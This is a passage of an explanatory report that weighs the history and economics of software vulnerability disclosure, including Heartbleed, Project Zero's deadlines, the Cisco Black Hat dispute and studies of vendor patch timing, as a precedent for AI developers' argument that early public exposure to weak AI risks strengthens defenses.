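# Software vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for the claim that early exposure to AI risks strengthens defenses

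## What is the claim, and why is software security cited for it?

Software vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security defect in a program, either only the people who maintain it or everyone. Security researchers and software companies have argued for about thirty years over which approach leaves users safer, and have gathered a fair amount of data in the process. Some writers on artificial intelligence, and some of the companies that build it, now cite that history to argue that the public should see dangerous AI abilities early, while the abilities are still weak, because people build defenses against dangers they have seen.

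In April 2014 Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, told the maintainers of OpenSSL about a mistake in their code that became famous as Heartbleed. OpenSSL is a free library that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their traffic. One of its functions let a visitor's computer check that the connection was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The visitor also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. Anyone who sent a single byte and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got back the byte plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The maintainers added the missing length check and released a corrected version within about a week.

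The AI case dates from February 2025, when OpenAI released the system card (the document in which a developer reports its safety tests) for its research assistant, deep research. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner took that sentence as a sign that work should begin on countermeasures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks. The public warning thus came while the dangerous ability was still weak, but unlike with a software flaw, no maintainer could fix the problem by adding a missing line of code and distributing a corrected version.

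### The vocabulary of software flaws

Heartbleed was a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a defect in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids. A script that sends the false length and collects the leaked memory is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack. The corrected version of OpenSSL was a patch, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only those who install it. If a server's operator ignored the news in April 2014, the server remained just as vulnerable, and many more people now knew how to attack it. The vendor is the company or project that maintains the software and can issue the patch. Security researchers use the word even for volunteer projects that sell nothing.

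A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before a patch exists, so called because the vendor has had zero days to fix it.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing after a patch or a deadline, whichever comes first. The embargo is the time in between, when everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet so that the vendor can prepare a patch. An embargo can fail because of a leak or because somebody else finds the same flaw, which is called independent discovery. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found Heartbleed at about the same time as Mehta and without help from Google. Independent discovery limits how much anyone can gain by keeping a flaw secret.

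### The case for letting people see AI early

This report uses "exposure hardening" to mean the claim that early, visible, weak forms of an AI risk lead society to build defenses before strong forms arrive. The fullest version from a developer is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from March 2025. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive work. If progress comes as a jump, today's weak systems teach little about AGI, and the best a developer can do is practice by handling them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and that "deployment aids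 rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

In its strongest form, the argument is that real users, some of them malicious, find uses that laboratory testers didn't think of, and that early release lets them do so while the system is still too weak to do great harm. The developer studies what they did and builds better safeguards into the next system. Meanwhile, schools, banks and governments adjust to each modest step. An advocate can add that companies keep making progress internally even when they hold systems back, so the public eventually meets a strong system without having practiced on weaker ones.

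The claim depends heavily on continuity between models, but OpenAI wrote in the same post that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that some future model might be too risky for ordinary release. OpenAI might then test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies the model had developed. So even the developer's own version of exposure hardening has a limit, though the post gives no way to tell when a model has reached it.

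Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that the post shifts the burden of proof, subtly tipping the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused the company of rewriting its own history. This is a serious complaint about how a company might use the argument, but exposure could harden defenses even if a company released too much.

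Software security is cited as proof that the mechanism has worked before. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI credited internet safety to a whole field of encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, rather than to any single policy or company. This field reduced the risk to a level society could live with, OpenAI wrote, and the company wants an "AI resilience ecosystem" on the same model. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explained the causes in more detail. The internet enabled new kinds of attack, such as worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), which did billions of dollars in damage. Rather than restrict access to computers, defenders improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing, got better at patching, and set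 up bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws to the vendor.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. For a while attackers had a complete advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action might have reduced the harm in that period. The worms were a full-strength danger for their day, not a weak preview of a later one, and the defenses came afterwards. This history therefore most directly supports the claim that societies learn from damage. It gives less direct support to exposure hardening, the more hopeful claim that societies can learn from a warning.

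In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Wojciech Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity. After Edison's power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing bodies and a national code followed. Zaremba sees one critical difference, which is that society had millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, but has only years for AI.

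Another difference makes software a better precedent than electrical codes. Attackers read security advisories, whereas nobody studies an electrical code for ways to hurt people. Any claim that publicity helps defenders therefore has to account for how it affects attackers too, and people in software security have tried to measure both effects.

OpenAI's position has changed since 2025. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But they want limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and labs would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The two did not specify where the first limit should sit or who would check that labs kept to it, as Constantin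 (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the 2025 argument, exposure is a source of defenses. The 2026 proposal is compatible with learning from release, but at the points that matter most, it requires some defenses to be in place before exposure.

### Four steps

Exposure hardening is a chain of claims, and each link depends on the ones before it:

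1. Exposure gives defenders knowledge they lacked.
2. Someone is moved to act on that knowledge.
3. A repair exists.
4. The repair spreads before attackers hold the strong form.

The first three hold almost trivially for Heartbleed. OpenSSL's maintainers did not know about the missing check, they were the obvious people to act once Mehta told them, and the fix was a few lines of code. Only the spread of the patch was in doubt, because the operators of a very large number of servers had to install it.

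The biology warning looks different at every step. It's unclear how much people who already worried about engineered pathogens learned from a sentence in a system card. The sentence didn't name anyone responsible for responding. Money can partly make up for that, and Zaremba reports that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, with biology among its first areas. But Toner's countermeasures are large public programs, and none removes the danger the way a length check removes a memory leak.

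The last link also means something different in the two fields. A software flaw has no weak form. Heartbleed could leak a server's keys from the day its author wrote it, and once it was made public, operators raced to install the patch while attackers wrote exploits. AI abilities usually appear in a weak form first, and the hope behind exposure hardening is that this gives defenders time to prepare. Toner calls the time between an ability's first demonstration and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity, describes a similar "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, and urges them to find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available.

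For hacking, that window has already opened. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its internal scale. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

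How much time defenders get depends on the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's 2025 recommendations describe two views of the future. In the first, AI behaves like earlier technologies and society adapts in the usual way. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, and OpenAI concedes that the usual way of adapting, including ordinary regulation, might then achieve little. The company recommends building a resilience ecosystem in both cases. That may well be right, but if the second view is correct, the record of the internet is a much weaker reason to expect the ecosystem to be ready in time.

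A failure at one of the later links can be worse than no exposure, because attackers also learn of the danger and defenders can't repair it in time.

### Three things that "exposure" can mean

People who cite the security precedent often use one word for three different acts: publishing a specific flaw, publishing a research result, and releasing a system whose abilities people can see. OpenAI's model Astra can illustrate all three. Someone who uses Astra to find a defect in a web browser and publishes the details is publishing a specific flaw. OpenAI published a research result when it announced that the model had reached the Critical level, and it releases a system when it offers the model to customers.

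A published software flaw is in a specific product with an identifiable vendor. Once everyone has installed the vendor's patch, the details are of little use to an attacker, so the risk from publishing them shrinks over time.

Research results vary more in how much they help attackers. Announcing only that a model can do something dangerous gives attackers no method, though it may tell them where to look. A paper that explains how to strip the safeguards from a whole class of models helps them much more, and the method may keep working for years because no single vendor can fix the whole class.

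Releasing an AI system lets other people use its abilities, whereas readers of a report only learn what someone else did with them. Developers can release a system to different degrees. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, change its safeguards and withdraw it. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, and the company can't recall or update every copy. In a 2025 safety post, OpenAI accepts that a decision to share weights should take account of how a malicious party could modify the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release, with more openness where developers have demonstrated safety and less where there are credible threats. Disclosing a software flaw doesn't involve quite the same loss of control, because the vendor can still issue a patch after a careless advisory.

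The evidence from security is mostly about publishing specific flaws, including how quickly vendors patched them and what attackers did in the meantime. The AI claim is mostly about research results and released systems. The size of the effect in software doesn't show that it would carry over to AI, so anyone citing the security evidence needs a separate reason to think it would.

Security has some experience with releasing powerful tools. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, which feed software malformed input to see what breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which work out what input would reach a given part of a program. For years, both have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them and, by Kapoor and Narayanan's account, benefited more than attackers did. This is probably the closest thing in security to the release of a capable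 AI system, and it counts in favor of openness. But their account is historical and doesn't compare the number of attacks with and without the tools. They also credit the outcome partly to defenders having deeper access to the systems under test and a security industry that paid for much of the work.

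## What did security researchers disagree about, and what rules did they settle on?

Until the early 1990s, people who found a software flaw usually told the vendor and kept quiet. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which opened in 1988 as a clearinghouse for these reports, checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details once there was a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, thought this gave vendors no reason to hurry, since they could avoid embarrassment indefinitely by not producing a fix. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

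In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where researchers could expose flaws that vendors refused to patch (The Cyber Post, *Iconic BugTraq security mailing list shuts down after 27 years*, 2021). Elias Levy, who later moderated the list, summed up its principle as "what the hackers know the public should know, too" (InternetNews, *Government Against Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*).

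### The case for publishing everything

Schneier described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger is small while nobody knows about the flaw, and it rises with each person who learns of it. It jumps when someone writes an automatic exploit, because people with no skill can then attack. It falls after the patch comes out, though never to zero, since many users don't install patches. Schneier called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". Publishing the flaw raises the curve for a while, so it reduces the total danger only if it also shortens the curve enough to offset that rise.

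He thought it did, because vendors respond to embarrassment, but he didn't think vague warnings would embarrass them. A vendor can deny a vague report, and can call a detailed one theoretical if it comes without working code. His example was Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video and withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. Potential buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel.

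Secrecy also doesn't protect users from an attacker who has already found the flaw. USENIX (1999) set out the full-disclosure view that anyone who finds a flaw should expect that someone else has found it or will. Users are then better off knowing, even without a patch, because they can sometimes switch off the faulty feature or block access to it. *Social Factors Affecting Security*, a set of slides on the "myths of full disclosure", makes the good counterargument that skilled hackers may have known these techniques, but "script kiddies", who run other people's tools, did not. It adds that researchers looked for many of the flaws only to publish them.

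Schneier concluded in 2001 that full disclosure "helps much more than it hurts". He based this on about eight years of watching the industry, and economists only began to measure the effect a few years later.

### The case for holding back details

Scott Culp ran Microsoft's security response center in 2001, when worms such as Code Red and Nimda were attacking networks around the world. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) argued that researchers had helped the worms' creators by publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used. Some of the worms contained the same exploit code that researchers had published, down to the file names. "It's high time the security community stopped providing blueprints for building these weapons," he wrote.

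Culp also disputed the claim that users need the details to protect themselves. In most cases, he argued, the patch is the only protection, and an administrator can install it without knowing how the attack works. The details also didn't frighten people into acting. Patches had been available for as much as a year when the worms struck, but few users had installed them. This is strong evidence against publishing ready-made exploits. It is much less relevant to whether to publish a flaw that the vendor has left unpatched, because the vendors in Culp's cases had already released patches.

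At the Black Hat security conference in 2002, Richard Clarke, President Bush's adviser on cybersecurity, argued against disclosing vulnerabilities before they were patched. "It's irresponsible and sometimes extremely damaging to release information before the patch is out," he said. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, then the government if the vendor did nothing, and everybody else only after the patch was out. Richard Smith, a security professional, told InternetNews that he opposed releasing exploit code but that Clarke's plan would work only in a perfect world. He said that finders often couldn't locate the right person at a vendor, and that programmers saw fixing old bugs as a chore like taking out the garbage.

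Schneier and Culp were closer than their language suggests. Schneier favored giving vendors a few weeks' notice. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. They mostly disagreed about whether researchers should publish demonstration code and who should decide the date of disclosure.

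### Governments that keep flaws

Intelligence agencies have a different reason to keep flaws secret, since a flaw is useful for spying only until the vendor fixes it. In April 2014, three weeks after Heartbleed became public, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, denied that the government had known about it but defended keeping some flaws secret. He argued that disclosure can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. He said officials weigh that loss alongside factors such as how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the government could use it briefly before disclosing it.

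This is a serious argument as long as the secret is kept. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows attack tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry worm used it the next month. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the worm appeared, but many computers still lacked it. Governments have interests both in using flaws and in fixing them, which policymakers call offensive and defensive "equities". *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who sees the tension between these interests growing.

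### How coordinated disclosure works

Most researchers who find flaws in order to get them fixed now follow some version of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other developers, states its disclosure deadline in that first report (Project Zero, 2019).

If a vendor says a flaw is harmless or won't be patched, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment. This gives vendors a reason to examine reports properly before dismissing them.

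If the vendor accepts the report, the embargo continues while its engineers write and test a patch. Organizations differ on whom else to tell. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows sharing with trusted parties who can help with the solution and with at-risk operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero by default refuses to tell third parties, even those the flaw affects, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

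Releasing the patch reveals part of the vulnerability, because attackers compare the new version of the program with the old one to see what changed. The details are then published, and defenders use them to check that the patch works and to look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

Project Zero gives a vendor that misses the deadline up to 14 more days, but only if the vendor commits to shipping a fix in that time. Otherwise the team publishes the flaw. By July 2025, it had published 95 unpatched flaws out of 2,131 reported with a 90-day deadline. The team argues that this helps attackers little, because a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, and anyone able to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. This is the team's judgment of its own policy, and it depends on unpatched cases staying rare.

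### Why the threat matters

In *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, the economists Nizovtsev and Thursby model a vendor's decision to fix a flaw. Developing and distributing a fix costs the vendor a fixed amount *F*, and each successful attack causes a reputational loss of *L*. The vendor issues a fix only if it expects its total losses from attacks, with later losses discounted, to exceed *F*. While only a few people know about the flaw, attacks are few, and waiting can cost the vendor less than a fix. After publication, all *B* attackers strike at once and the vendor faces a loss of about *B* × *L*, which the model assumes is enough to make it patch immediately.

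The finder in the model is an ordinary user who wants to avoid being a victim. With *W* such users, someone who publishes has a *B*/*W* chance of being hit, at a cost *C*. The expected loss is therefore

ε × (*B*/*W*) × *C*,

where ε is a discount, because attackers need time to turn the information into an attack. Staying silent avoids the mass attack but leaves the flaw open for the next discoverer, who may be an attacker. Nizovtsev and Thursby found that publishing can be the rational choice even for people who care only about their own losses, and that under some conditions it makes society better off.

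In this model the finder always tells the vendor at once, and either publishes at the same time or doesn't publish. A deadline lets the finder tell the vendor now and publish later. A vendor that expects publication on day 90 can compare *F* with *B* × *L* before anyone has attacked, and if *F* is smaller, it saves money by patching before then. The finder gets the repair without publishing an unpatched flaw. But this works only if the vendor believes that the finder will publish when the deadline passes.

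That is why Project Zero almost never extends its deadlines. By its own count, it had extended 10 out of 2,103. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor design flaws, and it waited 216 days before disclosing them.

The model leaves out Culp's main worry because, in it, the danger ends as soon as the vendor releases a fix. Nizovtsev and Thursby point to related work in which slower patching did not change the results qualitatively. Still, users who patch late benefit less from a quick fix than the formula implies.

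### Choosing the number of days

CERT/CC replaced its old policy in 2000. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from October 9, CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the report, with or without a patch. It could change the date for active attacks, very serious threats or repairs that required changing a technical standard. CERT/CC would still not publish exploit code, according to ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000).

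The disclosure deadline is still 45 days. CERT/CC considers that hard enough for a large organization to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. One reason it gives for having a deadline is that, without a responsible way to publish, people who find flaws feel they have to publish on their own to coerce the vendor.

Microsoft preferred to delay publishing attack details. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, reported that the company had formed a coalition with five security companies. Members would leave attack details out of their first public advisory and could add them 30 days later. In the meantime, they could share the details with law enforcement, each other, and clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Levy called this an "information cartel" and said that security firms benefit from limiting the information because it makes them look better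 to their customers. Christopher Klaus of Internet Security Systems, one of the five companies, said the group was only creating a standard.

The coalition grew into the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (Fisher, 2003) covered the group's draft rules that June. OIS used 30 days from the report as a starting point for agreeing how long the vendor needed, so its 30 days measured something different from the coalition's. The rules were voluntary, and researchers were criticizing them by August, according to *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* (Fisher, 2003).

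Google's own researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Project Zero, which started in 2014, gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Early in 2015 it published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products whose deadlines had run out. It then added the 14-day grace period, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported.

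The later changes concern what happens after a vendor releases a patch. Up to 2019, Project Zero could publish as soon as the vendor fixed a flaw. Willis (2020) announced that it would instead wait the full 90 days even if the patch came early, so that faster patching would give users more time to install it. He also wanted vendors to use the time to fix the underlying cause, since attackers could often revive an exploit after a superficial fix. A year later, Willis (2021) reported that vendors weren't patching much faster, and gave users a separate 30 days to install patches. The table shows how many days after reporting a flaw Project Zero publishes technical details.

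| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 100, in the grace period | No patch and no grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Day 20 or later, at the researcher's discretion | Some time after day 100 | Day 90 or later, at the researcher's discretion |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
| Since 2021 | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 90 |

The deadline is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already using. In 2021, Willis expected to shorten the general rule to 84 days plus 28 the following year, but it was still 90 plus 30 in 2025. Since then, AI tools that find flaws quickly have led people to dispute the 90-day deadline itself.

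In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each vulnerability report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker may fix its driver long before the phone makers who use the driver pass the fix on to their customers. With early notice, the phone makers know to expect a fix. Each announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but omits technical details to avoid giving attackers what Willis called a "blueprint".

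The trial was still running in November 2026, and its public record shows that deadlines don't always produce timely fixes. On November 3, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue reports without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest dated from March. For most of the flaws vendors had fixed, Project Zero listed the date the first user's device was protected as "Unknown".

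### Cisco at Black Hat, 2005

In 2005 Michael Lynn, a 24-year-old researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was studying IOS, the operating system of the Cisco routers that carried much of the internet's traffic. By Lynn's account, quoted in ndansmith's *Wired Interviews Mike Lynn*, Cisco had told ISS that it was impossible to run an attacker's code on IOS, and annoyed managers told him to prove Cisco wrong. ISS reported the flaw he used, and Cisco patched it in April, according to TechSpot's *Security researcher quits job to defy Cisco*. Routers running older versions of IOS were still at risk.

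Lynn was due to present the work at Black Hat in late July. eWeek's *Cisco Tries to Quash Vulnerability Talk at Black Hat* reported that Cisco and ISS decided in early July that he shouldn't, to give Cisco more time to protect IOS. When they learned he still intended to speak, they demanded that the organizers cancel the talk. Workers cut about 20 pages out of the printed program, and Cisco ordered the destruction of 2,000 CDs. Schneier (2005), in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, accused Cisco of going to "inordinate lengths" to keep the facts from its customers.

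Lynn told ISS and the organizers that he would comply, but then he resigned and gave the talk. He demonstrated a takeover of a router but left out the details that would have let others copy it without repeating his research. Cisco and ISS went to court, and Lynn agreed in a settlement to erase his material, keep the attack secret and stop distributing his slides, according to *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb* (Zetter, 2005). But less than a day after the companies won an injunction, Tech Monitor reported, his slides were on several popular websites, including technical details he had removed from the version he showed on stage.

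A Cisco spokesperson correctly told Tech Monitor that Lynn had presented no new flaw, which helps explain why the two sides couldn't agree on a date. A patch had been out for about three months, so Lynn's talk would have met Clarke's condition, and he withheld the instructions that Culp objected to. But he revealed a method by showing that a familiar kind of memory error could give an attacker control of a router, which Cisco had called impossible. Patching one flaw didn't stop people from using the method on the next. An embargo on a flaw can end when the patch is released, but Cisco wanted its embargo to last until it had made the whole operating system resistant.

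Black Hat later claimed on its website that administrators had patched thousands of routers since the talk and wouldn't have done so otherwise. The conference had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can know what those administrators would have done without the talk. The companies' attempt at suppression clearly failed, since it put more technical detail into circulation than Lynn had given his audience.

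### What is now standard or law

Two international standards describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they should investigate and repair flaws internally. Both are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, binds manufacturers who sell software and connected devices in the EU. They must have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

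The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send them a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It must also inform affected users, but it doesn't have to publish the technical details. Manufacturers don't have to file these reports for a flaw that no one is exploiting. The Act also sets no deadline after which a researcher may publish a flaw the manufacturer has failed to fix, so researchers and coordinators still set that deadline themselves.

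## Does publishing a flaw make vendors fix it sooner?

A researcher who gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it assumes that the vendor would rather write a patch than see the details published. The case for early exposure to AI risks similarly assumes that people act on a danger once it is public. Economists have tested this assumption for software on real patches.

The main test is by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and followed 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. One flaw often affects several vendors, because they share code or follow the same standard, so the data contain 1,429 vendor-vulnerability pairs. They concluded that disclosure more than doubled the rate at which vendors released patches, but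 the paper's simple averages appear to show the opposite. A later reanalysis of the data also got its own result backwards.

### The vendor's costs

Nizovtsev and Thursby's model was about whether a vendor fixes a flaw at all. Arora and colleagues assume that it will, and ask when. If the vendor takes *t* days, it chooses *t* to minimize

*C*(*t*) + λ × *L*(*t*).

*C* is the cost of producing the patch. It falls as the vendor takes more time, since rushing means pulling engineers off other work. *L* is what customers lose to attacks before the patch arrives, and it grows every day. λ (lambda) is the share of those losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost sales or a damaged reputation. It is usually well below 1 because software licenses tend to disclaim liability.

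The vendor does best to wait as long as another day reduces *C* by more than it adds to λ × *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw is secret but a few attackers have found it, and customers lose $20,000 a day. If λ is 0.1, the vendor bears $2,000 of that, so it waits until another day would save it less than $2,000. Then someone publishes the flaw, many more attackers can use it, and customer losses rise to $100,000 a day. The vendor's share is now $10,000, so it should stop waiting once another day would save it less than $10,000, which happens sooner.

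Publication can also raise λ, since a customer who loses data through a secret flaw may never learn which product to blame. But if λ stays zero, publication does not make the vendor fix the flaw sooner, however bad the attacks get. The model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, which has to be estimated from data.

### What the data showed

Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws by using the hazard, which is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. They found a hazard ratio of 2.45 for disclosure, meaning that on any given day, a vendor whose unpatched flaw was public was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch as a similar vendor whose flaw was still secret.

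Their model puts the expected patch time at 28 days if the public learns of the flaw as soon as the vendor does, and at 63 days if the flaw stays secret. An earlier version of the work, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch (a ratio of 2.37) and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The ratio is nearly the same in the later version, but the time saved is larger, at 35 days.

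The effect was larger when CERT/CC disclosed the flaw, with a ratio of 3.91. In the 2006 version, Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors found its analysis of each flaw useful. That would fit Schneier's complaint that vendors dismiss reports they can call vague or theoretical. CERT/CC may also have picked flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

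A further check on 99 Microsoft flaws gave a ratio of 3.05. The sample is small but useful, because with only one vendor the result can't come from fast companies happening to have more of their flaws published than slow ones.

### Why the averages point the other way

Vendors in the study patched undisclosed flaws in about 34 days on average, while the averages for disclosed flaws ranged from 49 to 61 days. This difference does not by itself show that publicity makes vendors slower.

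Comparing patch times for disclosed and undisclosed flaws can make publication appear to slow vendors down, because a flaw counts as undisclosed only if nobody published it before the patch, and a fast vendor leaves little time for that. Suppose publication has no effect, and five vendors will patch the same secret flaw on days 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. A researcher publishes the details on day 30. The first two vendors have already patched, so their cases count as undisclosed and average 15 days. The other three count as disclosed and average 60 days. The disclosed cases took 45 days longer on average only because the fastest vendors had patched before publication.

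The same problem affects the comparison with flaws that were public from the first day, even though those weren't sorted by the vendor's speed. The undisclosed group has lost many of its slow cases, because a slow vendor gives outsiders more time to publish. Its 34-day average is therefore too low to represent how long vendors take to fix a flaw that stays secret.

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. A patient has to survive long enough to receive a treatment, so a careless comparison can make the treatment look like the cause of the survival. Similarly, a flaw has to stay unpatched long enough for someone to publish it. The remedy is to count the days before and after publication separately. A flaw that someone publishes on day 20 and the vendor patches on day 50 counts as 20 secret days without a patch, followed by 30 public days that end with one. The analyst can then compare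 how soon vendors patch public and secret flaws that are still unpatched at the same age. Arora and colleagues' ratio of 2.45 comes from this comparison.

### Jones's reanalysis

In 2016 Derek Jones reanalyzed Arora and colleagues' data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, a post on his blog Shape of Code. He first plotted how long flaws went unpatched, and the public ones lasted longer, as in the raw averages. Jones guessed that people tend to keep the most severe flaws private and that vendors fix severe flaws first. To allow for that, he fitted a Cox model, the standard statistical model for the time until an event, with severity as a variable. He concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws take 35% longer on average, which would support Arora and colleagues.

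But his printed output implies the reverse. In a Cox model, a positive coefficient means a higher hazard, so patches arrive sooner. Jones coded private disclosure as 1 and public disclosure as 0, and after averaging roughly over severity and year, he got a coefficient of 0.3 for private disclosure, which gives a hazard ratio of e^0.3, or about 1.35. Vendors in his model released patches for private flaws at a 35% higher daily rate, which Jones misread as a longer time to patch. When the sign is read correctly, his model agrees with his plot and contradicts Arora and colleagues.

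The model has other problems, though, so it would be a mistake to count this as a failed replication. Its coefficients imply very different effects in different years. For a flaw of average severity, the ratio of private to public patching speed is about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003, so by the last year public flaws were getting patches faster. Vendors may have changed that much in two years, but a fault in the model's setup seems more likely.

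Jones knew that some flaws are private at first and become public before the patch, and his data file appears to split each of these cases into two rows. However, his formula uses an end date for each row but no start date. A flaw published on day 20 and patched on day 50 would then count as public for all 50 days, which brings back the bias that the splitting should remove. His output also counts 2,081 patches, although 1,429 pairs can produce at most 1,429. Unless he used a larger file than the one the paper describes, some patches are counted twice. If the extra patches are in the private rows of the split cases, they make patching after private disclosure look faster than it was.

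Jones's analysis is not much use as evidence for either side. He called the general quality of the model "very poor". He later added a version that fitted the data somewhat better and reported that patches took 63% longer under private disclosure. But he did not print the output that would show whether he had read the sign of the effect correctly.

### How far to trust the estimate

People chose which flaws to publish, and their reasons may have been related to how quickly a patch was likely to come. This could bias comparisons of published and unpublished flaws in either direction. If researchers hold back severe flaws, as Jones supposed, and vendors fix those first, a comparison that ignores severity understates the effect of publishing. If researchers mostly publish flaws that are simple to explain, those may also be simple to fix, and the comparison would overstate the effect. Analysts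 can adjust for severity because public databases score it, but there is no score for how hard a patch was to write.

In two-thirds of the cases, the public learned of the flaw at the same time as the vendor, so the estimate mostly compares full disclosure with secrecy. It is much weaker evidence about publishing after the vendor has had 45 or 90 days to work in private, which is the choice most researchers face now.

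The secrecy in the comparison was also incomplete, because CERT/CC's 45-day rule applied for most of the study period. A vendor that heard about a flaw from CERT/CC knew that publication was coming, and some vendors in the secret group probably hurried for that reason. If so, the difference in patching speed between publication and secrecy with no deadline is larger than Arora and colleagues measured, and their ratio leaves out the effect a deadline has before publication.

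The data is also old. Microsoft only began issuing patches on a fixed monthly schedule in October 2003, and few companies at the time paid outsiders for reports. Public embarrassment may do less to speed up a vendor that now employs a team to handle such reports. It is fairly believable that publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it sooner, since this follows from a sensible model and holds up in the Microsoft check, but there is no good reason to apply a factor of 2.45 to vendors today. A patch that arrives in 28 days instead of 63 may still leave users worse off if attackers have the details for all 28.

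### Where the pressure comes from

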